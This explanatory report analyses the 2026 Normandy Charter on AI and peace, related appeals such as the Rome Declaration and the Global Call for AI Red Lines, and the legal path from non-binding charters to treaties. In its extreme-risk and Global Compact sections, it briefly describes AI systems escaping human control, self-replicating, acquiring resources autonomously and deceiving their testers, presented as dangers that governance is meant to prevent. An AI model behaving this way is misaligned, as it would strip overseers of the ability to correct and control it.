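# A peace-oriented ethical charter for artificial intelligence as a step toward a binding treaty

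## Charters, treaties and the steps between them

An ethical charter for artificial intelligence (AI) is a statement of principles for building and using AI systems. Its signatories endorse the principles without taking on legal duties. A treaty is a written agreement under international law that binds the states that consent to it. People who write charters often hope that governments will turn them into treaties. In April 2026, alongside the Normandy World Peace Forum in France, students of the French foreign ministry's diplomatic college worked on one such charter. Its preamble, as published by Normandy for Peace, offers an ethical framework "with a view toward a future international legal instrument" on the extreme risks of AI.

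Diplomats call it a staged approach when a non-binding text comes first, with the stated aim of a treaty later. Whether this can work for AI depends on what has to happen between the two.

### What makes a text binding

States bind themselves by consent, and the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets out the rules for giving it. The Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", so a document's title does little to determine whether it is a treaty. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a 1999 glossary, explains the most important requirement, which is that the parties must have intended to create legal rights and duties.

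It can be hard to tell whether a text was intended to be binding. The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists who set out and develop the rules of international law, is still working on how to identify that intention. Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, reported the position of the Commission's drafting committee as of June. Under the committee's draft, a clause declaring a text non-binding is "normally sufficient" to identify the intention, but other provisions may contradict it. Where a text has no such clause, the reader weighs all the available elements together, case by case. Fife's example of a misleading label is a memorandum of understanding between Somalia and Kenya. Governments often choose that form for non-binding deals, but the International Court of Justice held in 2017 that this one was a treaty.

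Consent to a major treaty usually takes two acts. First a representative signs, which fixes the text and signals that the state means to go on, but does not yet bind it. Signature carries one lesser duty: until the state makes clear that it will not join, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Ratification, the state's final consent to be bound, comes later, and the interval gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. (For routine treaties the negotiators can agree that signature alone will do.)

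A treaty binds its parties only from the date it enters into force. Most treaties among many states require a minimum number of ratifications first, and some require particular states to be among those ratifying. The parties must then perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. A state that has not joined has no obligations under the treaty, but a rule in it may still bind that state as customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding.

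A charter signed by a region, a class of students or a group of Nobel laureates fails the first of these tests. Under the United Nations' 1969 convention, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can commit a state by virtue of their office. Almost everyone else needs a document of authority called "full powers". If someone without authority claims to conclude a treaty for a state, the act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. A region has slightly more standing in international law than a laureate. The draft that Fife presented covers non-binding agreements by ministries, cities and units of federal states, such as sister-city agreements, but the committee deliberately excluded private bodies. A text that only private persons sign is therefore not even a non-binding international agreement in the Commission's sense. No court can convict anyone under Article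 6 of the Normandy Charter, although it declares that negligent developers "shall incur civil and criminal liability".

### Five kinds of text

Diplomats use the same words for binding and non-binding documents, and "charter" is the most confusing of them. The United Nations' guide reserves the term for particularly solemn instruments and notes that it has an emotive content going back to Magna Carta. One example it gives is the Charter of the United Nations of 1945, which is a treaty. The AI charters adopt the solemn name but are not legally binding.

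A declaration is a formal statement of principles by governments or private persons, normally without legal force. Governments often choose the word to show that they are stating aspirations, as in the Rio Declaration of 1992 on environment and development. But the Joint Declaration of 1984, in which Britain and China settled the future of Hong Kong, is a treaty. A code of conduct is more practical and lists what its subscribers should do. States that subscribe to the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, for instance, make a political, not legal, commitment to notify one another before they launch ballistic missiles. Lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning written norms that aim to guide conduct but are not legally binding.

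Framework conventions and their protocols are binding treaties. A framework convention sets aims and institutions and leaves the detailed duties for later. A protocol, in this sense, is a further treaty that adds specific duties to an existing one. The standard example is the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer of 1985, followed by the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits the substances that destroy ozone. This approach also proceeds in stages, but states ratify a binding treaty at each stage. The Normandy Charter mentions an "annexed protocol" that might set up an international oversight body. A protocol to a non-binding charter would be no more binding than the charter unless states separately consented to it as a treaty.

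### Extreme risk, and peace in two senses

An extreme risk is a risk of irreversible or global-scale harm, such as AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Such harm could come from malicious use, malfunctions or systemic risks, the three categories of cause summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives offensive cyber capabilities and strong manipulation skills as examples of AI capabilities that could cause it. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) describes a scenario in which companies and armies hand more and more decisions to autonomous systems and people lose the ability to intervene, with outcomes that could include human extinction. Experts differ widely on the probability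 of losing control, according to the summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

The boundary matters more for a treaty than for a charter, since states will want to know what they are giving up. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws it very broadly, to include inequality, economic loss and unwelcome changes in social values. A ban that broad would extend far into ordinary economic policy. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) instead tries to put severity and persistence on numerical axes. One reference point is a 2011 US government threshold, which classes an event such as an earthquake or a cyberattack on infrastructure as national in scale if direct losses exceed $100 million. The playbook converts dollars to points by the formula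 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴). On this scale, $100 million is about 54 points and $550 trillion is 100, and each tenfold increase in loss adds a little under seven points. The playbook describes its boundary for existential catastrophe as only illustrative.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines rest on the claim that some risks are intolerable outright, whereas definitions of AI thresholds are still largely qualitative. The Normandy Charter's threshold is also qualitative. The charter prohibits systems liable to create "an extreme, irreversible, or global-scale risk to humanity", gives four broad examples, and leaves a future international classification to determine which systems qualify.

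Peace also needs a definition, because the word has two established senses. Johan Galtung, the Norwegian sociologist who helped to found peace research, distinguished them in the 1960s. Negative peace is the absence of war and other direct violence. Positive peace also includes social justice, so a country at war with nobody can still lack it if its institutions leave some people to die of hunger or preventable disease. Later writers commonly include the rule of law in positive peace. The Normandy Charter adopts the wider sense in its preamble, where peace is more than the absence of conflict and presupposes justice, security, cooperation and respect for the rule of law.

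An ordinary list of AI ethics principles includes fairness, transparency, privacy, accountability and human oversight, and is aimed mainly at companies and public agencies. The Normandy text includes most of these principles. Its peace orientation adds a ban on machines that make life-and-death decisions, a ban on mass surveillance for military or security purposes, and priority for AI that helps to resolve crises peacefully or narrows the technological gap between states. The first two additions matter most because they cover armies and security services. Bengio and colleagues observed that early governance initiatives often left out military systems altogether.

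*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats a military or corporate race as a cause of catastrophe in its own right, since rivals under pressure may give AI systems decision-making power before anyone can control them reliably. If that is right, peace and extreme risk are linked, because restraint between armed states is part of preventing loss of control. Peace in the wider sense is harder to write into a treaty. Inspectors might establish whether a weapon selects its targets without a human decision, but they would find it much harder to tell when a state has broken a promise to favour AI that improves living conditions.

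### The six steps

Between a charter and a treaty that states obey lie six steps, each with its own test of success.

1. Someone writes the text. Success is a finished, public document with clauses specific enough for a government to accept or reject.
2. Governments endorse it. Success means that people entitled to speak for states sign it, vote for it, or adopt a declaration that plainly takes over its content. Support from companies, mayors or scholars may help, but does not meet this test.
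3. States agree on a negotiating mandate, a formal decision to start writing a treaty, with a forum and usually a deadline. A decision to "discuss" or "consider" the subject falls short.
4. States adopt a treaty. At an international conference the default rule is a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting. Success means that the adopted text still contains the charter's central duties.
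5. The states whose conduct matters ratify. For AI these are above all the states that host the leading developers or build the military systems in question. Success means that the treaty enters into force with those states inside it, and without reservations (statements by which a state exempts itself from particular provisions) that empty the central duties.
6. They comply. Success is conduct that stays within the treaty's limits for as long as the danger lasts, including where a state would have preferred to do otherwise.

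The order can vary, and many treaties began without a charter. But success at one step does not imply success at the next. The law of treaties is a mild example. The General Assembly passed its first resolution convening the conference in December 1966, and the conference adopted the Vienna Convention in May 1969. Although its rules are largely technical, the convention did not enter into force until January 1980, more than ten years later. States adopted a companion convention, on treaties with international organisations, in 1986. It was still not in force when the United Nations issued its guide thirteen years later.

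Weapons treaties are harsher examples. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons passed the fourth step when it came into force in 2021, but it has failed the fifth because no state that possesses nuclear weapons has joined. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 failed at the sixth step when the Soviet Union, which had ratified it, ran a large secret weapons programme. A state can also lawfully stop complying with a treaty by withdrawing from it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examined the termination terms of these two treaties and several other arms and environmental agreements. The terms deal mainly with how a single state may withdraw, and none sets out conditions for ending the whole treaty.

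One step can succeed without the next, because different people take them and must give up different amounts to do so. Students can write a charter during a masterclass. A minister can easily endorse it because endorsement creates no legal duty, so the endorsement is little evidence that a parliament will ratify a treaty or an army will give up a weapon. The chance of failure also accumulates across the steps. If, purely for illustration, a finished charter had an 80 per cent chance of passing each of the five remaining steps, given success at the one before, it would pass all five about one time in three.

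### What kinds of evidence there are

No single kind of evidence covers all six steps. The charters show what their drafters wanted and whether a negotiator could use the wording, which bears only on the first step. Theory can explain why a non-binding text might make a treaty easier to reach or take its place, but not how often either happens. Experiments are the best tool for isolating cause and effect, though their subjects are usually individuals, who may not behave as governments do. Case histories can establish that a route from declaration to treaty exists and trace who did what along it, but historians write more about declarations that became treaties than about forgotten ones. Counts of many cases correct for this if they include the failures. They still cannot easily separate the effect of a declaration from governments' tendency to issue declarations on subjects where they were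 already willing to act. The record of AI principles and promises is closest to the question but also the shortest. Since most of those promises are non-binding, it bears more on endorsement and voluntary compliance than on how states would treat a ratified treaty.

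## The Normandy Charter, the Rome Declaration and related appeals

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, proposed a global charter for AI in a 2018 paper for the European Parliament's research service, well before the Normandy forum took up the idea. Since September 2025, three more appeals have called for international rules on the most dangerous kinds of AI: the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the Normandy Charter and the Rome Declaration. A think tank that helped with the Normandy Charter has also published a plan for the agreement it wants governments to reach.

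### How the Normandy Charter came about

The charter goes back to a masterclass in Caen on 8 April 2026, the day before the forum opened. The masterclass aimed to produce a draft charter of values on the use of AI. The Normandy region organised it for the Collège des Hautes Études de l'Académie Diplomatique (CHEAD), the foreign ministry's diplomatic college. Its partners were the Moho, an innovation centre in Caen, and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. Normandie pour la Paix's *Dossier de presse* (2026), the forum's press kit, lists the day among its masterclasses for professionals, so calling the participants "students" may be misleading.

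Strategic Foresight Group's *Normandy Forum for Peace* (2026) gives the fullest account of the day. Sundeep Waslekar, the Group's president, ran the afternoon session. He sorted AI models into those for the general market, those that aid scientific discovery, and "menace creating models" that can produce chemical and biological weapons, replicate themselves or escape human control. In his view, only the last kind needs to be contained. The participants then discussed the charter, which the region planned to issue after getting more feedback from the students and "other stakeholders".

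It is unclear whether anyone has signed the charter. In the preamble, "the signatories" adopt it, but Normandy for Peace published the text without naming any. The region's printed record of the forum, Normandie pour la Paix's *[Des]espoirs de paix*, published in August 2026, reports the charter's "adoption" and credits the partners but also names no signatories.

The region gave more detail about its earlier appeals. Four Nobel laureates, including Mohamed ElBaradei and Denis Mukwege, helped draft its 2019 peace manifesto, according to Normandie pour la Paix's *The Normandy for Peace International Action Plan*. Strategic Foresight Group's *Normandy for Peace Framework* (2024) lists the region's president, one of its vice-presidents and Waslekar as the first signatories of the region's 2024 action plan. That plan also made a more specific treaty demand than the charter does, calling for a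 convention prohibiting the use of AI in connection with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

So the charter exists as a finished text, and there is no public sign that a government has endorsed it.

### What the charter requires

The preamble reaffirms the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two human rights covenants of 1966, the European Convention on Human Rights and the Geneva Conventions. The European Convention is the only regional instrument in a text meant to apply globally. Neither the United States nor China can join it, and their negotiators would probably strike the reference.

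Article 1 requires an assessment of the effects on individuals and societies before any AI initiative goes ahead. It also ranks the protection of people and peace above profit, power and convenience.

The central demand, in Article 2, is that humanity must remain in control of AI "under all circumstances". Nobody may deploy a system with significant influence over people or institutions without "genuine, informed, continuous, and effective human oversight". Control means being able to supervise, understand, correct, suspend or interrupt the system. From the start, designers of high-impact systems must build in a reliable emergency shutdown that "competent authorities" can activate when they identify a serious risk. Anyone affected by an automated decision must be able to challenge it and get a human to intervene.

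The shutdown clause is probably the most usable in the charter, because an inspector could test whether a shutdown mechanism works. The clause does not specify which country's authorities may use the mechanism when a company in one country runs a model for users in another. The mechanism also cannot shut down copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

Requiring people to "understand" a system is far more demanding. Researchers cannot yet explain in detail why large neural networks produce the outputs they do, so a strict reading would keep most leading models out of any influential role. Article 4, on transparency, is milder. It requires high-impact systems to be documented, traceable and auditable, but explainable only "to a degree compatible with their nature and uses". The drafters did not reconcile the two standards. They also left the competent authorities to decide what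 counts as an AI system.

Article 6 prohibits extreme-risk systems at every stage, from design to deployment. Its four examples are systems that pose a massive or uncontrollable lethal risk, escape human control on a lasting basis, give a single actor critical power over essential global infrastructure, or can do severe systemic harm to societies or ecosystems. The first two are close to what Waslekar wanted to contain. The other two go much further. One company's dominance of cloud computing might count as critical power over infrastructure, and a social media algorithm might count as causing systemic harm. An international classification is supposed to settle such cases, but the article does not assign anyone to write it, and developers cannot know what is banned until someone does.

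The liability clause is unusually tough for a statement of principles. Designers, developers and operators are liable under civil and criminal law for damage that results from "manifestly insufficient safety measures", and they must prove that they took every precaution one could reasonably expect. Shifting the burden of proof makes sense in a civil claim, where the victim usually cannot see inside the company. In a criminal trial it is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence, which the European Convention and one of the 1966 covenants both protect. Liability also arises only after the damage, so it can help with irreversible harm only as a deterrent. The clause covers those who build and run the systems but has no matching rule on the responsibility of states.

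Article 7 opens with an absolute rule: "No machine shall be entrusted with the power to decide over life or death." The next sentence is weaker. It prohibits lethal autonomy "lacking meaningful human intervention", which implies that autonomy with enough human intervention is acceptable. If a weapon picks its own targets while an officer watches and can call it off, an army could argue that the weapon complies with the second sentence, and it is hard to say whether it breaches the first.

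The same article bans mass surveillance for military or security purposes where it enables generalised targeting, predictive profiling or "disproportionate infringements" of fundamental freedoms. Governments will usually claim that their own surveillance is proportionate. The drafters also based the whole article on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which has little bearing on peacetime surveillance. Human rights law would be a better basis, and the preamble already cites it.

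Article 8, by contrast, lists the sovereignty of states among the "overriding imperatives", without making clear what they override. A government could cite this to keep inspectors out. The rest of the article is stricter on developers. It requires that AI systems that might compromise critical infrastructure be banned or strictly regulated, and that deployment stop at once where there is serious uncertainty about a system's effects.

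Several articles have little to do with extreme risk. Article 3 keeps AI in healthcare subject to human medical judgement and the patient's consent. Article 9 gives priority to peaceful and beneficial uses of AI. Article 10 requires computing power to be proportionate to "the social utility pursued" and large deployments to undergo an environmental assessment first. Article 5 bans cognitive manipulation and organised disinformation, and requires labels on content that AI has substantially shaped. It also obliges digital companies to limit the mass spread of "such content". Read literally, that covers all content requiring a label, whether true or false, which the drafters can hardly have intended.

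Only Article 11 addresses who would check compliance. It provides that an annexed protocol "may specify" the membership and tasks of an international oversight body and how it would operate alongside the United Nations, but the published charter has no such annex. The clause does not commit the signatories to creating the body, and it gives the body no power to inspect a laboratory or demand documents. This is the largest gap in a text meant to lead to a treaty. The gap is wider in the region's printed summary of the charter, which lists ten principles and leaves out Article 11. The summary also replaces the future legal instrument with a reference to contributing to the international governance of AI.

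In the final clause, the signatories pledge to keep AI under human control and to act "without delay" against any drift that could threaten humanity, legitimate institutions or future generations. The clause includes no date or forum for talks and no request that any government convene them.

In April the Strategic Foresight Group reported that the charter "concludes with the need for a Global Compact on Extreme Risks". That phrase does not appear in the published text, where the nearest equivalent is the preamble's "future international legal instrument". Either the drafters changed the ending after the masterclass or the Group described it loosely. The difference in wording has some legal significance, because a legal instrument would normally bind its parties, whereas a compact need not. The United Nations' 2018 migration compact, for example, is expressly non-binding.

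### The Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks

Strategic Foresight Group set out its own idea of a compact three months later in *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a 90-page report it launched in Geneva on 6 July. The Group argues that governments with very different political systems are already moving towards similar rules on the worst risks, and that an agreement could build on this.

ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation that co-hosted the launch, has published the report's four categories of extreme risk:

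- offensive cyber capabilities, with particular concern about AI in the warning and decision systems for nuclear weapons;
- help with making biological and chemical weapons, where the report points to evidence that non-experts using advanced models can write laboratory protocols of nearly expert quality;
- manipulation of the public on a large scale;
- irreversible loss of human control, through capabilities such as self-replication, acquiring resources autonomously and deceiving the people who test the system.

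The compact would aim to prevent two "ultimate dangers", according to a summary ICT4Peace (2026) published before the launch: AI that enables weapons of mass destruction, and irreversible loss of control. Mass manipulation fits neither, so the compact looks narrower than the report's own list of risks, and it is much narrower than the Normandy Charter. States would agree on minimum safeguards, such as testing models before deployment, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting incidents, but there would be no central regulator.

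At the launch, Waslekar suggested a threshold for high-risk models of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ units of compute, the total number of calculations used in training. A number like this is easy to write into a treaty and easier to check than "extreme risk". But it is a rough proxy, because smaller models can also have dangerous skills. Agreement on the number is not guaranteed either, since the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk from 10²⁵, a tenth of Waslekar's lower figure.

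The report's most original idea is "demand-side governance". Most AI rules apply to the developer, so they depend on the few states where the leading developers are based. The Strategic Foresight Group wants importing states to set conditions for any AI system that operates in their markets. They could require risk assessments and safety certificates, refuse to buy uncertified systems for public services, or require operators to carry insurance. Developers would then have to comply to enter those markets, wherever they are based. Brazil and South Africa can bargain with their large markets, and the United Arab Emirates with its heavy investment in AI infrastructure. Speakers at the launch named minerals as another source of leverage.

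This would help if the states whose conduct matters most refused to ratify an AI treaty, because importers could start without them. But market access gives the least control over the dangers the compact is meant to address. A model could escape control inside a laboratory before it reaches any market, and a military model may never be for sale. The report cites openly released models as one reason rules on developers fall short, but an import certificate would not stop a terrorist from downloading one either. Demand-side rules could still make developers more careful in general, since few would want to build one version for Brazil and a less safe one for everyone else.

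There is some evidence of convergence, but it is limited. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an article in support of the report, cites frontier risk frameworks in China and the United Arab Emirates, guidance in the European Union and India, and laws in Brazil and South Korea, although the report's own summary describes the Brazilian and South Korean legislation as still in development. In the United States, Congress and a dozen state legislatures were debating thresholds and reporting rules. These measures differ greatly in legal force, and governments that share the same worries at home may still not accept obligations towards one another.

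Thomas Greminger directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), another co-host. In *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks* (2026), he argued that shared perceptions of a threat may be enough for rivals to cooperate, and described the compact as "a rather light form of regulation". The GCSP did not endorse the report, and its publication *The essential convergence* (2026) carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own. ICT4Peace reported support from the heads of several international organisations and from "representatives of governments in Africa", but did not identify these representatives as speaking for particular states.

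### The Rome Declaration

Ten days after the Geneva launch, Nobel laureates and other experts issued a declaration with a narrower treaty demand. They had met from 14 to 16 July 2026 at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence near Rome, for an assembly on AI and nuclear war. Clarke reported in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) that more than 200 people took part, including nuclear weapons researchers, religious leaders and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

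The venue was chosen deliberately. In May Pope Leo XIV had published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on AI and human dignity. In the passage that Greminger quoted in Geneva, the Pope wants AI "disarmed", meaning freed from the mentality of armed competition and the race for ever more powerful algorithms. He also calls for "robust legal frameworks" and independent oversight because he does not think moral arguments are enough. In *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*, Pugwash, the scientists' organisation that helped to arrange the meeting, credits the encyclical with inspiring the event. The declaration uses the Pope's phrase "unarmed and disarming peace" in its subtitle and supports further efforts "in the spirit of" the encyclical.

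The declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), has six principles. The first, on disarming "the next arms race", is that governments and developers should share the benefits of AI and show restraint in its most destabilising uses. Another, on responsible development, is that companies should publish the principles that guide their models' behaviour and be liable for the models' adherence to them. The declaration also says that nobody should start "fully-automated recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, unless there is a way to monitor and halt it.

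The treaty demand comes under responsible use. The participants want a treaty that prohibits "the reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, to preserve meaningful human control. They ask for no treaty on any other use of AI. "Reckless" is a weak word for a prohibition, because every nuclear power will consider its own integration careful. The preceding sentence, which says that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon, would serve a negotiator better. The United States and China already said much the same to each other in 2024, so this demand also has the best chance of early endorsement by governments that matter.

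Under responsible governance, the participants want governments, companies and international bodies to "enable coordinated slowdown" at the frontier of AI, which would require common tools for verification and evaluation. This line made the headlines. Since the verb is "enable", they are asking for the means to slow development, and the text does not specify when to use them, how much to slow down or for how long. That may be deliberate, because a slowdown that nobody can verify would mainly penalise the developers who keep to it.

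The remaining principles concern the education of young people and nuclear disarmament. The disarmament section is longer and more detailed than anything on AI, with specific steps such as lower alert levels, more time for decisions and a move away from launching on warning. It seems to draw on decades of experience in drafting such lists.

The declaration was "adopted by the participants" and lists no names, so readers cannot tell from the text which laureates endorsed it or whether the AI companies' staff did. Either way, the staff's attendance does not commit their employers.

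In a commentary that Clarke quotes, Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security policy group, called the declaration "a useful starting point" whose practical value "will depend on what follows". He wanted governments and international organisations to turn the principles into rules, and developers to make the relevant systems transparent. The criticism is fair, because the declaration names no government to sponsor the treaty, no forum for negotiating it and no deadline. It still goes further than a similar assembly in Chicago a year earlier, which asked only for more dialogue between states on the implications of AI. Two weeks after Rome, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders published "Pacing the Frontier", an appeal for international work on ways to slow automated AI research.

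### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The campaign for red lines began earlier and has the clearest timetable. Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA* (2025), or Global Call for AI Red Lines, at the United Nations in September 2025. A red line is a specific, internationally agreed ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The signatories asked governments to reach a political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to ensure that it was operational and robustly enforced. The organisers intend this agreement to lead to a treaty.

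More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (computer science's highest honour) and 11 former heads of state and ministers. From the AI industry, OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer signed as individuals, and the Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. No government has signed, and the highest-ranking politicians who signed are out of office.

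The call drew such wide support partly because it does not specify where the lines should be, so signatories only had to agree that there should be some. The organisers offer examples, including bans on delegating nuclear launch decisions to AI, on deploying systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction, on systems that replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and on systems that nobody can shut down immediately if people lose control of them. But the campaign endorses none of these in particular and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

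The proposed route to a treaty was a series of meetings. States could endorse the first red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and the United Nations' AI dialogue in Geneva could record a clearer set in July. By December, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of willing ministers would launch them. The treaty would need a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee it. The organisers have in mind something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the technical checks.

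Governments had not reached the agreement by the summer of 2026. In an update written before the July dialogue, the organisers report six workshops in five countries and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty. The same six areas of risk kept coming up at the workshops, which the organisers take as a sign of convergence. For the Indian summit, the first date on their route, they list a workshop but no endorsement by states. The deadline is the end of December. The organisers asked for what amounts to a negotiating mandate by then, which is the third of the six steps, but by mid-year they had not clearly succeeded at the second.

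| | Normandy Charter | Global Compact report | Rome Declaration | Global Call for AI Red Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Authors** | Masterclass for the diplomatic college; publisher: Normandy for Peace | Strategic Foresight Group, with AI experts from several regions | Participants in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly | CeSIA and The Future Society, organisers of the *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA* |
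| **Addressees** | States, companies, scientists, citizens | Governments, including those that import AI | Governments, AI developers, researchers, international organisations | Governments |
| **Scope** | Nearly all uses of AI, civil and military | Extreme risks only | AI and nuclear weapons | Unacceptable risks, still to be defined |
| **Extreme-risk clause** | Ban on designing or deploying extreme-risk systems, pending an international classification | Minimum safeguards against AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction and loss of control | No automated launch decisions; no fully automated self-improvement without means to monitor and halt it | Examples only, such as bans on unauthorised self-replication |
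| **Verification** | Possible oversight body, with no stated powers | Testing before deployment, incident reporting, import conditions; no central regulator | Shared verification and evaluations, without detail | Auditable checks and an independent body |
| **Stated route to a treaty** | "Future international legal instrument"; no forum or date | A compact between states; legal force not specified | Treaty on AI in nuclear command; no forum or date | Political agreement by the end of 2026, then treaty negotiations |

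## Theories of how non-binding texts help or hinder a treaty

The Normandy Charter's drafters expect a legal instrument to follow, but they do not explain what would lead states to adopt one. Lawyers and political scientists have proposed several ways a non-binding text can lead to a treaty, each under certain conditions. Some also think such a text can hinder a treaty.

### Soft law as a first stage

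The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal judge how hard or soft a law is on three dimensions, whereas many lawyers only distinguish binding texts from non-binding ones. Shaffer and Pollack (2010) adopt and explain this scale in *Hard vs. Soft Law*. Obligation is the degree to which a text legally binds the parties. Precision is how exactly it defines what they must do. Delegation is how far they let a third party, such as a court, interpret and apply the rules. Law is hard when all three are high, and it softens when any of them weakens. A treaty can therefore be soft if its duties are vague or no third party may rule on them.

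The Normandy Charter imposes no obligation and involves almost no delegation. Its precision varies. It calls for a shutdown mechanism that an inspector could test, but its ban on "extreme" risks depends on a classification that does not yet exist. Precision is the only one of the three dimensions that authors without public authority can supply themselves.

States have good reasons to choose softer agreements. A hard commitment is more credible because breaking it brings heavier sanctions or more damage to a state's reputation. For the same reason, governments bargain over it longer and harder. Abbott and Snidal expect states to prefer soft law when many parties are involved, the facts are uncertain, ratification at home is difficult, the subject is politically charged, or some states would gain more than others. All of these conditions apply to extreme AI risk. A soft text is quicker to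 agree on and easier to revise. Its defenders add that governments may promise more when they don't have to worry about enforcement.

Abbott and Snidal also describe three pathways to deeper cooperation, which states can combine. States can start with a framework convention and add detail, start with a few parties and admit more, or start with a non-binding instrument and make it binding later. The staged approach to an AI treaty relies on the third pathway. David Trubek and his co-authors, whom Shaffer and Pollack cite, think non-binding standards can become binding "once uncertainties are reduced and a higher degree of consensus ensues".

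That condition assumes that governments learn faster than the technology changes, which is doubtful for AI. It also assumes that learning brings governments closer together, but it may drive them apart. A government that does not know whether it will lead in AI has some reason to accept limits on whoever does, and it loses that reason once it knows it is ahead. The text must also produce information for governments to learn from. Incident reports of the kind proposed for the Global Compact would do so, but the Normandy Charter has no provision for states to share what they find.

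Guzman and Meyer (2010) observed in *International Soft Law* that scholars have not reached consensus on soft law. According to Shaffer and Pollack, Andrew Guzman argues that governments choose a soft text when they are unsure what they will want later, because breaking it will damage their reputation less. If he is right, choosing a charter over a treaty is evidence that the signatories want to keep the option of abandoning their commitments.

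### Persuading enough states

Abbott and Snidal mostly take states' interests as given. Constructivists, a rival school, think these interests can change, and that texts and campaigns help to change them. The best-known constructivist model comes from Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and argue that a successful norm goes through three stages.

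First, people with strong convictions, called norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments to adopt a new norm. They need an organisation to work from and language that makes others see the problem as they do. If a critical mass of states adopts the norm, it reaches a tipping point. A cascade follows, in which other states join quickly, even without pressure at home, because they want to look legitimate, fit in, or be well thought of. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop discussing it.

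Women's suffrage fits the model well. Campaigners met at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848, but only twenty countries had given women the vote by 1930. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930 no country had acted without strong domestic pressure, but afterwards several did.

Finnemore and Sikkink concluded from research that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before a third of all states have adopted it. That would be about 65 of the 193 members of the United Nations. It also matters which states adopt the norm, because some are critical, meaning that it cannot achieve its purpose without them. Not every critical state has to agree. For example, the norm against landmines spread although the United States stayed outside the treaty. But a landmine ban saves lives in every country that observes it, whereas a promise by 65 states without advanced AI developers never to build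 an uncontrollable system would leave the danger almost unchanged.

The model also helps judge which clauses might spread. Norms tend to spread more easily if they are clear and specific, if they prohibit bodily harm to innocent people, especially when the chain from cause to effect is short, or if campaigners can attach them to an existing prohibition. By all these criteria, the Normandy Charter's rule that no machine may decide over life or death is more likely to spread than its ban on systems that might escape human control, because the harm from such systems has not yet happened and would come through a long chain of events. A ban on AI help with biological weapons could draw support from the existing ban on the weapons themselves.

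Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that many norms never tip, and that nobody had a theory of why tipping occurs or a way to predict it. If the tipping point can be recognised only by the rush that follows, a campaigner cannot know in advance whether the 65th signature will matter. The early stage can also be very slow. An early stage of eighty years would be useless for AI, though the landmine campaign was far quicker.

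These theories offer a practical test of whether a norm exists. Governments that feel bound by a norm explain themselves when they depart from it, as the United States did over its landmines in Korea. By this test, a charter has begun to work when governments that ignore it feel they need to justify doing so.

### Turning practice into customary law

A norm can also become law without a treaty, as a customary rule. States must follow it in practice and believe that the law requires them to, a belief that lawyers call *opinio juris*. In a classification that Shaffer and Pollack reproduce, the legal scholar Christine Chinkin counts some soft law as "emergent hard law", meaning that states may later negotiate it into a treaty or it may harden into custom. Custom is attractive to a charter's drafters because it binds states that never signed anything, unless they objected persistently while the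 rule was forming.

In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised the UN General Assembly on whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. The Court accepted that Assembly resolutions, although not binding, can sometimes be evidence of a customary rule or of a growing belief in one. Their weight depends on their content and the conditions in which states adopted them. The Assembly had repeatedly declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal, but several of those resolutions had passed with substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions, and the Court held that they did not establish the necessary belief. It also declined to infer that belief from fifty years without nuclear use, because states disagreed deeply about what that restraint meant.

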